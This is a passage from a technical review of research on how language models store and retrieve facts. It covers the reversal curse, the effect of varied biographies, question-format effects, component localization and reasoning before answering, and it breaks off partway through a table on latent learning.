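Varying the biographies of some people also improved the model's accuracy on questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original people kept a single biography each, with its sentences in random order. After finetuning on questions about the celebrities only, accuracy on the original people was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% without the celebrities. In a more realistic version, with biographies written by the language model Llama, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probing confirmed that the original people's attributes could now be read from their names.

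Whether a model can retrieve a fact therefore depends partly on the other biographies in its training data, as well as on how often and in what forms that fact appeared. The model learned from the celebrities' biographies to link attributes to names, and it stored other people's attributes in the same way. The celebrities' biographies helped less when their format differed from that of the other biographies, for example when only the celebrities' sentences were shuffled. Replacing them with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not make the other people's facts retrievable.

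Mixing questions into pretraining had a similar effect. When the model trained on everyone's biographies and on questions about half the people, it correctly answered more than 85% of the questions about the other half, even with only one fixed biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for a test, because the model first picked up facts from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies.

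Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer a partial explanation of the celebrity effect. They trained a 44-million-parameter model on similar biographies, changing the wording and sentence order at every exposure. The model first learned how common each attribute was overall. Its performance then plateaued for a long time before it began to learn facts about particular people. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

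The researchers traced the plateau to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Before the model can learn which university belongs to a name, it has to learn to use the name when predicting the university. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed this stage, the plateau disappeared. Frequent exposure to some people helps the model develop these patterns sooner, and it can then use them for everyone. But if exposure is too uneven, the model is slow to learn about the people who appear least often. Training on a small group first and then on everyone left the model with more knowledge than training on an even mixture did.

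Zucchet and colleagues also tested wording more directly by keeping 5 of the 25 templates for each attribute out of each person's training data and measuring accuracy on those. The model could fill in the right attribute in sentences it had never seen about that person. Random sentence order was crucial to this, and some variety of wording was also necessary, which agrees with the earlier results. But the model had seen the same templates filled in for other people, so the test used new combinations of person and template rather than wholly new phrasings.

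The results suggest that variety is best supplied early in training. Finetuning a trained model on new people made it lose much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, while it learned very little about the new ones. Including old biographies in the finetuning data only partly prevented the loss.

### Rewriting real documents

Allen-Zhu and Li recommended that developers use small language models to rewrite important but rare documents before pretraining. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes a later use of this approach on real text, in which developers used four language models to turn 178 official clinical guidelines into 17,800 documents. Some were paraphrases that also reordered the information, and others were Wikipedia-style articles. Together they contained about thirteen times as much text as the original guidelines and were produced to further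 pretrain an existing model.

The gains can be much smaller than in the biography experiments. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes rewriting the most useful factual sources in a large model's training data, motivated by Allen-Zhu and Li's work. Longer pretraining runs did not bring the expected improvement on tests of factual knowledge and sometimes scored below shorter runs. Extending the rewriting to a broader collection of web documents then added about three percentage points on the HardMultiQA benchmark in a short training run. A likely reason for the smaller gains is that the invented biographies started from the worst case, with only one text per person. Many facts on the web already appear in several forms, and a large corpus includes many well-documented people who can serve the same role as the celebrities in the biography experiments.

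More rewriting also brings diminishing returns. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) attributes this to a lack of diversity, because rewrites in many styles often cover much the same content. To increase diversity, the paper's method gives the rewriting model a specific question and asks for a document that would help to answer it. These documents were more diverse, and accuracy kept rising by about the same number of points each time the amount of synthetic text doubled. Part of this gain may come from bringing the training text closer to the questions users will ask, rather than from making facts usable in any wording.

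### Questions that require a further step

In *Part 3.2*, Allen-Zhu and Li started with the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. It could give almost everyone's birth date and the majors of 98% of people. They then finetuned it on questions that use these facts, again training on some people and testing on others.

Models failed at some questions that required no reasoning. A model that could state a full birth date might still be unable to give the year alone. American dates put the year after the month and day, and shuffling whole sentences doesn't change that order. Order also mattered between attributes. When the employer always came before the work city in the biographies, a model asked for both did almost perfectly if it gave the employer first, and far worse if it had to start with the city.

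Other questions asked the model to classify or compare. Some used birth months, and others used an invented "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 for each of the 100 majors. The model had to answer immediately in one condition and write out the attribute first in another. For example, when asked whether someone was born in an even month, it wrote "October" before answering yes or no. The table shows accuracy after finetuning with questions about 50,000 people.

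| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer | After writing the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was A born in a later month than B? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is A's major luckier than B's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much is A's major luckier than B's? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The even-month result is weak for a task that only requires sorting twelve months into two groups. With questions about 10,000 people, the model reached just 75.9%. Training with written steps did not carry over to immediate answers. A model trained both with and without written steps still scored only 55.0% on whose major was luckier when it had to answer immediately.

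The researchers repeated the test with a larger model and questions about 2.5 million people. They describe the model's immediate comparisons of majors as barely better than guessing. That description fits its 1.2% accuracy on the difference between two scores, but its accuracy on which major was luckier rose to 69.7%. The model is therefore extremely inefficient at answering that second question rather than completely unable to do so.

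A lack of varied wording can't explain these results, because the same model could retrieve the attributes when asked for them. Writing the attribute down puts it in context, where the model can easily use it. Similarly, in 2023 GPT-4 gave the right birth date for 99% of 4,779 people from Wikipedia, but when it had to answer immediately whether they were born in an even-numbered month, it was right 50.7% of the time.

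### Searching from attributes to names

The biographies put the name first, so a reverse question gives attributes and asks for the name. Allen-Zhu and Li call this "inverse search". In the easiest test, the model received all six attributes and had to give only the person's first name. Accuracy was close to zero on every version of the biographies that kept the name at the start, however much the wording and sentence order varied. Models more than five times larger, trained on far more varied biographies of up to 5 million people, did no better.

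This is a stronger result than the failure of paraphrases in the 2023 finetuning experiments because the facts were part of pretraining and the models saw far more examples of reversal. Berglund and colleagues showed their models at most a hundred facts in both orders. Here, 50,000 people appeared both in biographies and in reverse questions with answers, either during finetuning or mixed into pretraining. The models still could not answer reverse questions about anyone else. Forward questions mixed into pretraining in the same way had raised accuracy on other people to more than 85%, even when the wording of the biographies was not varied.

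Reverse accuracy was also near zero on one dataset that shuffles the sentences and puts the full name in each of them, even though the name comes after some of the person's attributes from the second sentence on. This is likely because the name has already appeared in the same biography, so the model can copy it from the context and never has to retrieve it using the attributes.

Accuracy improved only when the researchers moved the name's first appearance so that some attributes came before it. In one such dataset, the name appeared only at the end, so the model had to predict it from the attributes during training, which makes the test question a forward one. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot perform inverse search at all, and attribute this to left-to-right training. Their experiments support the finding for facts that appear in only one direction. They are weaker evidence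 about the cause, because all the models tested on inverse search shared the same training objective and general architecture. Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that masked training would not solve the problem, since models trained this way did badly even on most forward questions about these biographies.

They also looked for the effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly using texts with a known order. The test on celebrities' parents had no such texts. The conference version, an extended abstract also titled *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025), gives these scores for GPT-4.

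| Task | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Next or previous sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* | 65.9% | 0.8% |
| Next or previous line of a well-known Chinese poem | 66.5% | 7.3% |
| Last or first character of a four-character Chinese idiom | 90.6% | 17.6% |
| A person's birth date from the name, or the name from the birth date, city and occupation | 99% | 42% |

The last row is less reliable because the researchers chose people whose birth dates GPT-3.5 already knew, the same bias as in the celebrity test. The novel and the poems are an extreme case because they test verbatim recall of texts that people rarely write out in any other order. The researchers estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would supply the first character of the idioms more than 80% of the time, but they report no test of this.

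In one exception, GPT-4 could often name the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with the resulting number. Bible texts sometimes print the number before the verse and sometimes after it, so each recall step follows an order that occurs in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest adding line numbers to important documents as an alternative to reversing them.

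When the training text varies the phrases and neighbouring sentences around a fact, the model's recall of that fact no longer depends on them. Recall still depends on any order that all the variants share, such as the month before the year or the name before everything else. If every paraphrase begins with the person's name, a thousand of them help no more than one would with a question whose answer is the name.

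## The same fact asked in different question formats

Training on varied text lets a model retrieve a fact in sentences it has not seen before. Question formats differ in task as well as wording, since an open question requires the model to produce an answer, while multiple-choice and true-or-false questions only require it to recognise one. If a model stored each fact in a single record that it could use for any purpose, it should be able to use the fact in every format it has learned to handle.

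### Multiple-choice questions and the reversal curse

Lin and colleagues finetuned six chat models on the invented celebrities from the 2023 experiments, leaving out the facts that appeared in both orders. They then asked about each person in both directions, using open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For open questions, the score is the average share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply.

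| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The open questions reproduced the reversal curse. For name-first facts, the model almost never produced the right name without options, but it picked that name from four options 78.3% of the time. For description-first facts, it could usually name the person in reply to an open question, but it picked the right name from four options only 31.4% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The other five models showed the same pattern, and so did two models with 70 billion parameters.

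Lin and colleagues conclude from the name-first result that models can link a name and a description to the same person, and that the reversal curse is a failure of backward recall. Calderon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their Wikipedia tests, where providing answer options removed the disadvantage of reverse questions. They take this as a sign that the models hold the association in both directions.

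A model can answer a reverse question with options by using only forward links. The options supply candidate names, and the model can recall the description that followed each name in training and pick the name whose description matches the question. GPT-4 could use the same kind of forward search to find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A high score therefore shows that a model can use a forward link to answer a reverse question, but the model may have no backward link.

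Forward checking does not explain the failure on description-first facts. The model was trained to produce the name from the description, and its answers to open questions show that it can. To answer a multiple-choice question, it would only have to recall the name and find it among the options.

### Do models start from names?

To explain both results, Lin and colleagues propose that models start recall from names whenever a question about a person contains one. Multiple-choice questions always do, either in the question itself or among the options. After name-first training, starting from a name leads to the right description. Recall fails after description-first training because the model learned only the link from description to name, and it doesn't use that link when it starts from the name.

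The first evidence comes from written reasoning. The researchers asked four of the finetuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, then counted how often the subject of that sentence was a name. For description-first facts, the subject was a name in 90–99% of cases when the question gave a name, and in 71–89% when it gave a description. The original chat models also tended to make the name the subject when tested on 149 real celebrities, all of whom they could identify from a description.

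In one printed example of this failure, the training text described "the renowned composer" of "Abyssal Melodies" and then gave the name Uriah Hawthorne. Asked to match the description to a name, a finetuned Llama 2 began with a wrong option, Xavier Pendleton, wrote that he was the composer, and chose him.

These sentences are an imperfect guide to how a model answers immediately, because asking for them changed its accuracy. When the question gave a description, accuracy on name-first facts fell in all four models, in one case from 72.3% to 33.0%, while accuracy on description-first facts rose from near chance to 42–48% in three of the four. The rise might come from cases where the model began with the description, as the training text did, but Lin and colleagues do not report accuracy for those cases separately.

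They also measured which words in the prompt influenced the model's choice. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head assigns a weight to every pair of tokens. For each pair, the researchers computed

I = | Σₕ Aₕ · ∂L/∂Aₕ |

Here Aₕ is the weight that head h assigns to the pair, L is the loss on the model's answer, and the derivative measures how fast L changes with that weight. A high score means the connection matters to the answer. From the middle layers onward, the position where the model chose its option depended more on names than on descriptions.

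When a prompt contained several names or several descriptions, the researchers used the highest score among them, which favours whichever kind appears more often. Names still scored higher in questions with one name and four descriptions, so this choice does not explain the result. But the name's high influence does not establish that recall begins there, since a model also needs the name to identify whom the question is about.

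Names are usually much shorter than descriptions, which might make them easier starting points for recall. Lin and colleagues tested this by inventing names about as long as the descriptions, such as "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third". Multiple-choice accuracy was 52–61% on name-first facts and stayed near chance on description-first ones. Similarly, models could use facts about invented books in multiple-choice questions only if the training sentences had put the title before the plot. Models may depend on the name coming first because names are often the subject in ordinary prose. In a sample of Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, the name was the grammatical subject in 76.9%. Proving that this is the cause would require pretraining models on text where names are the subject more or less often.

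Word co-occurrence in training cannot fully explain these results. It could account for the name-first scores if the models chose the option whose words had appeared with the question's words. But names and descriptions appeared together just as often in the description-first sentences, and there the same models did little better than guess. An association that runs only from names to the words that follow them would fit the results, and multiple-choice scores cannot distinguish it from knowledge that the person composed the symphony.

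The wording of the replies suggests another partial explanation. In the printed example of a correct open answer, the model repeats the description before giving the name, which recreates the training sentence. The multiple-choice instructions require a reply that begins "I choose option", so the model has to choose before writing any such sentence. This could explain why models fail multiple-choice questions about description-first facts, even if they have no preference for names. It does not explain why they can still answer questions about name-first facts under the same instructions.

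Several attempts to fix this failure did not work. Extending training from 3 to 20 passes over the description-first facts left accuracy near chance. So did adding a second group of people with solved multiple-choice questions about them, which helped the models only with that group. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that practice questions about some people made facts about others usable, but their biographies put the name first, which suits a model that starts from names. Masked training, in which a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, raised the smaller Llama 2 model's score on open reverse questions about name-first facts from 0.3% to 92.1%, but the model still scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about description-first facts.

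Some gaps between formats come largely from how answers are scored. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Llama 3.1 model finetuned on medical multiple-choice questions became worse at open general-knowledge questions. Its accuracy on these fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its accuracy on the same facts with options barely changed. On 300 open questions that only the original model had answered correctly, 77.3% of the finetuned model's replies were too long or in the wrong format for exact match, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300. Wordiness could explain much of the gap in studies that compare exact match on open questions with multiple-choice accuracy, but it cannot explain Lin and colleagues' 2.7%, because their measure does not penalise long replies.

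### When a fact becomes available in each format

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 real facts through pretraining, whereas finetuning experiments add a few dozen facts at the end of training. They used 105 published checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OLMo-3-7B. The facts covered national capitals, official languages, the locations of landmarks and company headquarters, and the instruments that musicians play. The six question formats were sentence completion, filling in a blank, open questions, multiple choice, choosing the option that is *not* correct, and judging a statement true or false.

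Their reasoning was that facts in one shared store should become available in all formats together, once the model can handle those formats. Let E(f, t) be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves fact f in format t, and let E(t) be the first at which it retrieves at least a quarter of all the facts in that format. A shared store then predicts

E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, any other format), E(t) )

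For example, OLMo-3-7B reached the required level in multiple choice after about 99,000 training steps. If it could answer an open question about the capital of France by then, it should also have been able to pick Paris from a list. Elhelo and colleagues counted a fact as reliably retrieved if the probability of the right answer's first token exceeded 0.6 after they averaged it over ten phrasings and rescaled it so that guessing scores zero.

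The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that could test it in the 7B model, and for 50.3% of 1,074 in the 32B model. The researchers excluded pairs in which the fact appeared first in the format under test, because there was no earlier success in another format to base a prediction on. They also did not count a failure if the model had meanwhile lost either the fact in the other formats or its competence in the format under test. Counting those failures would raise the 7B figure to about 55%. Stricter and looser definitions of reliable retrieval gave failure rates between 33.5% and 50.9% across the two models.

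These failures are not all evidence of separate stores. A model that retrieves only a quarter of the facts in a format is still learning that format, so a fact may appear late because the model is not yet good at the format. When a fact first became available in a format that only requires recognition, such as multiple choice, it appeared on time in the other formats, other than true-or-false judgements, in 3–42% of cases, compared with 40–90% when it first became available in a format that requires the model to produce the answer. A single store could produce this difference if some facts were stored more weakly than others, because a weakly stored fact may be enough to pick an answer from a list but not to generate it. Elhelo and colleagues likewise suggest that recognition requires less knowledge of a fact.

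However, strength alone cannot explain all the results. Many facts that the model could already produce still failed to appear on time elsewhere, and Lin and colleagues' description-first facts were easy to produce but hard to recognise. If strength were the only factor, those description-first facts would have to be both stronger and weaker than the facts that models recognise but cannot produce.

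If retrieval depends separately on how well the model knows a fact and how well it handles a format, the log probability of a right answer should be the sum of one term for each. Elhelo and colleagues also tested this statistically and rejected it at every checkpoint. In the final model, particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation. But log probabilities cannot rise above zero, so a well-known fact will score close to zero in every format, while a weakly known one may drop much further in the harder formats. That alone would make the combination matter, even if every format drew on the same store of facts.

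### Searching for the parameters behind one fact in one format

The researchers then looked inside four other models, from the OLMo 2 and Google's Gemma 2 families. They used only facts that each model could retrieve in every format, so weak knowledge is less likely to explain the results. For each combination of a fact and a format, such as France's capital asked as an open question, they searched for a small set of attention heads and individual multilayer perceptron neurons that supports the model's answer.

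The search learns a mask that marks each component as selected or not. It adjusts the mask to minimise

L = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + β L_spar

The first three terms correspond to the conditions the set must meet, and the last penalises large sets, with β controlling how heavily.

- *Necessary:* setting the components' outputs to zero should push the model's probability of the right answer down to chance.
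- *Sufficient:* the researchers replace the name "France" in the prompt with meaningless letters, so that the model no longer knows which country the question is about. They then insert the outputs that the selected components had produced for the original prompt. This should restore the answer "Paris".
- *Specific:* neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.

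In OLMo-2-7B, removing the components for a country's official language in one question format reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Inserting the components' outputs into the damaged prompt recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy (above 100% means slightly better performance than on the original prompt). The researchers measured all this on phrasings they had not used in the search.

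The pattern also held in the largest model, Gemma-2-27B. Removing the components reduced accuracy on the chosen combination by 10–93% and changed the others by at most 2%. The insertion test had one clear exception. For official languages, the components that supported filling in a blank also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions.

In the main experiment, the sets for different formats could not overlap, because each search excluded the components that earlier searches for the same fact had selected. Elhelo and colleagues therefore repeated the searches without this exclusion, and the sets remained almost disjoint. On average, two formats shared 5% of the neurons in their combined sets and 0.6% of the attention heads. Random sets of neurons from the same layers overlapped by 0.4%, so the formats shared few neurons, though more than expected by chance.

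### What disjoint parameters can and cannot prove

Elhelo and colleagues argue that these results rule out a shared store of facts with separate machinery for each format. With that design, removing part of the store should damage a fact in every format, and removing a format's machinery should damage every fact in that format, but neither happened. The components they found each serve one fact in one format. They think it makes no difference whether these components are called storage or readout, because a readout that works for only one fact already encodes which fact it serves.

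The search penalises any effect on other formats and other facts, which weakens the argument. If a model had a shared store for the capital of France, removing it would damage all the formats, so the penalty would keep the search from selecting it. The results show that components specific to a fact and a format exist, but not whether shared components also exist. A search for components whose removal damages a fact in every format would test that directly.

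The insertion test has a similar gap. It transfers the outputs that components produced for a prompt containing the word "France". Earlier layers might have retrieved "Paris" from a shared store and passed it through these components. Inserting their outputs would then restore the answer even though the fact was stored elsewhere. Elhelo and colleagues caution that a sufficient set of components need not contain the whole fact.

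It is also unclear how much overlap to expect, because networks often have several groups of components that can do the same work. Two searches for the same fact in the *same* format might also return nearly disjoint sets. Without repeated searches within one format, which the researchers suggest as future work, low overlap between formats is hard to attribute to the formats. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Localization* (2024), argued that some facts have no fixed set of neurons, and that the neurons researchers find correspond to the query instead of the fact.

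If a model stores a separate copy of each fact for every question format, it must learn every fact once per format, and a developer who corrects a fact in one format may leave the error in others. If the model instead stores each fact once and needs only a route to it from each format, learning a format's route should make many facts available at once. Jang and colleagues found an effect of this second kind.

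Researchers trained two copies of a small model in two stages. In the first, they trained one copy on 1,000 invented capitals in five forms, including "Capital of A: B" and a question with its answer, and the other on the same capitals only as plain statements. In the second, both copies had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all as plain statements. The researchers then prompted both with "- Capital of X:", a list entry format that had appeared in neither stage. The copy trained on five forms answered 97.7% correctly and the copy trained only on statements answered 0.0% correctly, although both completed the trained statement almost perfectly.

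Because the second stage was identical, the successful copy must have learned how to answer such requests before it was trained on the new capitals. The first-stage facts did not have to be true or about capitals. Accuracy on the list entry was still 63.9% when that stage paired countries with the wrong capitals, and 90.0% when it used currencies. Quadrupling the training on the new capitals made no difference for the copy that had seen only statements.

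Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the hidden state just before the answer. Replacing the list entry's hidden state with the plain statement's raised accuracy on the list entry from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement reduced accuracy on the plain statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Most of the effect came from a single direction, which they obtained by comparing prompts of the form "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". That direction contains no information about capitals, yet adding it to the hidden state raised accuracy on the list entry to 92.1%. The weights already held the capitals in a form that the list entry could use, but the list entry's hidden state lacked this direction, which is the same for every fact.

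This does not contradict what Elhelo and colleagues found, because their search would have excluded any component that affects all facts in a format. The two studies also tested very different cases. Jang and colleagues used models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, newly learned facts, and a list entry that differs from the training sentence by only a few words, whereas multiple choice is a much larger change. Even among small changes, the route did not always transfer. Accuracy on "X's capital is" rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%.

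Large models have been trained on many kinds of question, so they should already be able to recall a fact in most question formats. Consistent with this, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in the 13 models they tested between questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording and natural rephrasings of the same questions.

### Writing before answering

Models can also recall some facts by writing other text before they answer. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested could complete nearly all the Wikipedia facts in their original passages. But for roughly a quarter to a third of those facts, the models failed at least one of four questions when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning first reduced that share to 11–12%.

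It is surprising that reasoning helps with such questions, because they have no intermediate steps to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated the cause using models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, so that the same weights answer in both conditions. They drew up to 100 answers per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k answers was right. The advantage of reasoning often widened as k grew, whereas it should have shrunk if reasoning only made already likely answers more likely. In one case, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with a right answer among the samples. Questions that the dataset's makers had labelled complex gained no more than simple ones.

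Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation, regardless of what the text says, because each additional token gives the network another pass to process the question. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. Adding more repetitions stopped helping at some length, about 2,000 tokens on the first set, and the gain never matched that of real reasoning.

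The remaining benefit comes from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any statement that linked the answer to the question, and gave the list to the model with reasoning turned off. This helped considerably more than meaningless text of the same length. For example, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately, but the right one when its prompt listed the first nine. The list probably recreates the order in which training texts name the kings, which makes the tenth name the natural next item. In such cases, the fact is still tied to its training context, and reasoning helps by rebuilding enough of that context for ordinary forward recall to work.

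A model can also get facts wrong when it rebuilds the context. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions might cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts with at least one fact and no false ones would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second.

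Elhelo and colleagues propose that reasoning also uses the components that serve other question formats. They removed the components for one fact in one format and compared immediate answers with answers after reasoning. For landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell by 20–72% without reasoning and by 12–30% with it, so reasoning prevented much of the loss. They then removed the components for another format, choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy most. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for immediate answers and by 11–31% for answers after reasoning.

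Both results fit the proposal. A model that writes "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt" before choosing an option turns a multiple-choice question into a sentence completion, and would need whatever components support completions. The second result could also arise because reasoning produces up to 200 tokens, which gives the damage more chances to cause a false statement. Gekhman and colleagues' findings show that false statements are associated with wrong answers.

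Models trained to reason don't necessarily reason well when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four such models with and without an added instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they do not do their best reasoning for recall by default. They do not need this instruction for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved their access to facts in their weights. As the paper points out, the most useful reasoning text for recall is whatever helps the model produce the fact, even if that text is not a logical argument or makes no sense to a reader.

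## The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Writing before answering can move a fact from a model's weights into its context, where the model may be able to use it in more ways. To measure how much this matters, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either by finetuning the model on them or by leaving its weights unchanged and putting them in the prompt before each question. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents, because the documents repeated some of the same facts and longer prompts caused interference.

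The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to several candidate answers, none of which appeared in the prompt. This makes the reverse questions harder than Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, because the model had no list of names to go through, recalling the facts about each.

### Celebrities, nonsense words and syllogisms

The documents about the invented celebrities from the 2023 experiments stated some facts only with the name first and others in both orders. The test gave the model the description from a name-first fact and compared the right name with three wrong ones. The model was almost always right when the documents were in the prompt, but almost always wrong after being finetuned on them.

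Lampinen and colleagues found that the finetuned model always favoured names it had learned to predict after a description. As in the 2023 experiments, this bias could hide a weak backward link.

A follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Flash, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), reduced this bias by also training the model to output names drawn at random from the whole set of 120. This gave the model practice producing every name, though still not after every description. It continued to fail on reverse questions, even with 16 attempts at each.

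Lampinen and colleagues also wrote a hundred comparisons between nonsense entities, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each appeared in ten documents with different opening phrases. The test checked whether the model then found "glon are less dangerous than femp" more probable than the same sentence with "more". The model again did better with the documents in its prompt than after finetuning on them, but by a smaller margin. Nonsense words may hide some of the prompt's advantage because they may make the prompt harder to use. Accuracy with the documents in the prompt also fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

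Another dataset contained 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to choose which of six conclusions about troff and yomp followed. The conclusions used "all", "some" or "no", with the two words in either order. The finetuned model did better than chance, but much worse than when the statements were in its prompt. The researchers suggest that training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" could make "All X include Z" more likely through word association alone. Association gives wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism, such as those with "some" in place of "all".

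### When finetuning alone can reverse a fact

Most real facts belong to a network of related facts, unlike the description of an invented celebrity. To test facts that are connected in this way, Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The training set had 2,200 short documents, mostly in the style of encyclopedia articles. Each wrong answer in the test questions was true of some other category, so the model couldn't pick the right answer just because its wording was familiar.

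Putting the facts in the prompt instead of training on them helped a lot on reversals and syllogisms, and a little even on forward questions that reworded the training sentences. It made almost no difference on questions about categories for which the documents gave only the parent category. Those questions were hard in both conditions.

Finetuning alone also produced correct reversals at a rate above chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could infer these answers from other facts. Suppose the training text includes "birds include eagles" and the test requires "eagles are a type of bird". Other documents may say that eagles have wings, that robins have wings and that robins are a type of bird. A model that has learned these facts in the order they are written could give "bird" a high probability after "eagles are a type of", even if it had never seen "birds include eagles".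 The inference is not valid, since bats also have wings, but it is often right.

Later work supports this explanation. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on a hierarchy ten times as large, with 64 candidate answers per question. The models did fairly well on reversals when shared features could help identify the right answer. Accuracy fell when the researchers drew the questions and the wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy, so that the right and wrong answers had similar features, as expected if the models had been relying on indirect associations.

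Such associations may also be too weak for a model to produce an answer when it has no candidates to choose from. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) required models to output the missing entity. It reports reverse accuracy near 0% after next-token training on four datasets, including the semantic hierarchy, and better results after masked training. The hierarchy test used Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, so the model's smaller size could also explain part of the difference from Gemini.

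The exception still matters in practice because finetuning a model on a company's full documentation supplies many related facts, which may let the model answer some reverse questions without having learned any backward links. The model is most likely to fail on reverse questions about isolated facts, such as which person holds a particular licence number, because nothing else in the text helps identify the answer.

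### Training on inferences drawn in the prompt

Since Gemini could reverse a fact in its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out the reversals and other inferences, then added these to the finetuning data. For single sentences, they gave the model worked examples, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". For whole documents, they put the full training set into the prompt, followed by one document, and asked for all the consequences the model could draw from it.

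Finetuning on the expanded data raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals from near zero to about the level reached with the facts in the prompt. On the semantic hierarchy, it often worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. It also helped the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. On some tests, including the syllogisms in the hierarchy, that model did worse with the documents in its prompt than after ordinary finetuning.

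The benefit was larger when the researchers split the expanded documents into separate sentences. If a document states a fact and then rephrases it, the model can predict the second statement largely from the first, so training does less to store the fact in the weights. When each sentence is a separate training example, the model has no earlier statement to copy. Splitting the original documents, which contained fewer restatements, sometimes lowered accuracy.

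This process adds no new information about the entities to the training data, because everything the model writes follows from the original documents. But it does add the reverse statement as a training sentence. Like training on reversed text, the method therefore does not show that a model can infer the backward direction.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether this kind of training teaches a general ability to reverse facts. They finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented categories but added inferences for only one set. On the other set, the model did no better than after ordinary finetuning. Every new collection of facts would therefore need its own inferences, and someone would have to decide in advance which kinds to include.

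They also trained the model to reason in writing. A separate model wrote a few example traces, and reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers. The training did carry over to the second set of categories. On the set used for this training, the model answered syllogism questions about as well as it did with all the documents in its prompt. It did much worse than that on reversals that it couldn't work out indirectly from other facts.

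In a printed example using the celebrity facts, the trained model was asked who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect, rejected her, recalled that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, and continued through the list. GPT-4 could use the same kind of forward search to find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that this method fails if the model never proposes the right name, and that models often make mistakes when checking candidates against facts in their weights. Accuracy on a single attempt remained low.

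### Latent learning

In experiments published in 1929, the psychologist Hugh Blodgett studied latent learning, which is what rats learn about a maze before they have any use for the information. Edward Tolman later developed the idea. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but when they returned hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to the right place.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that AI models mostly lack this ability. Training teaches a model what it needs for the task at hand, and a later task can draw on that knowledge only if that task provides a direct or associative cue. They illustrate this with four conditions, in which a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" answers a question with or without that sentence in its prompt.

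| Question | Fact in the prompt? | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Yes | Right |
| Who did Plato teach? | No | Right |
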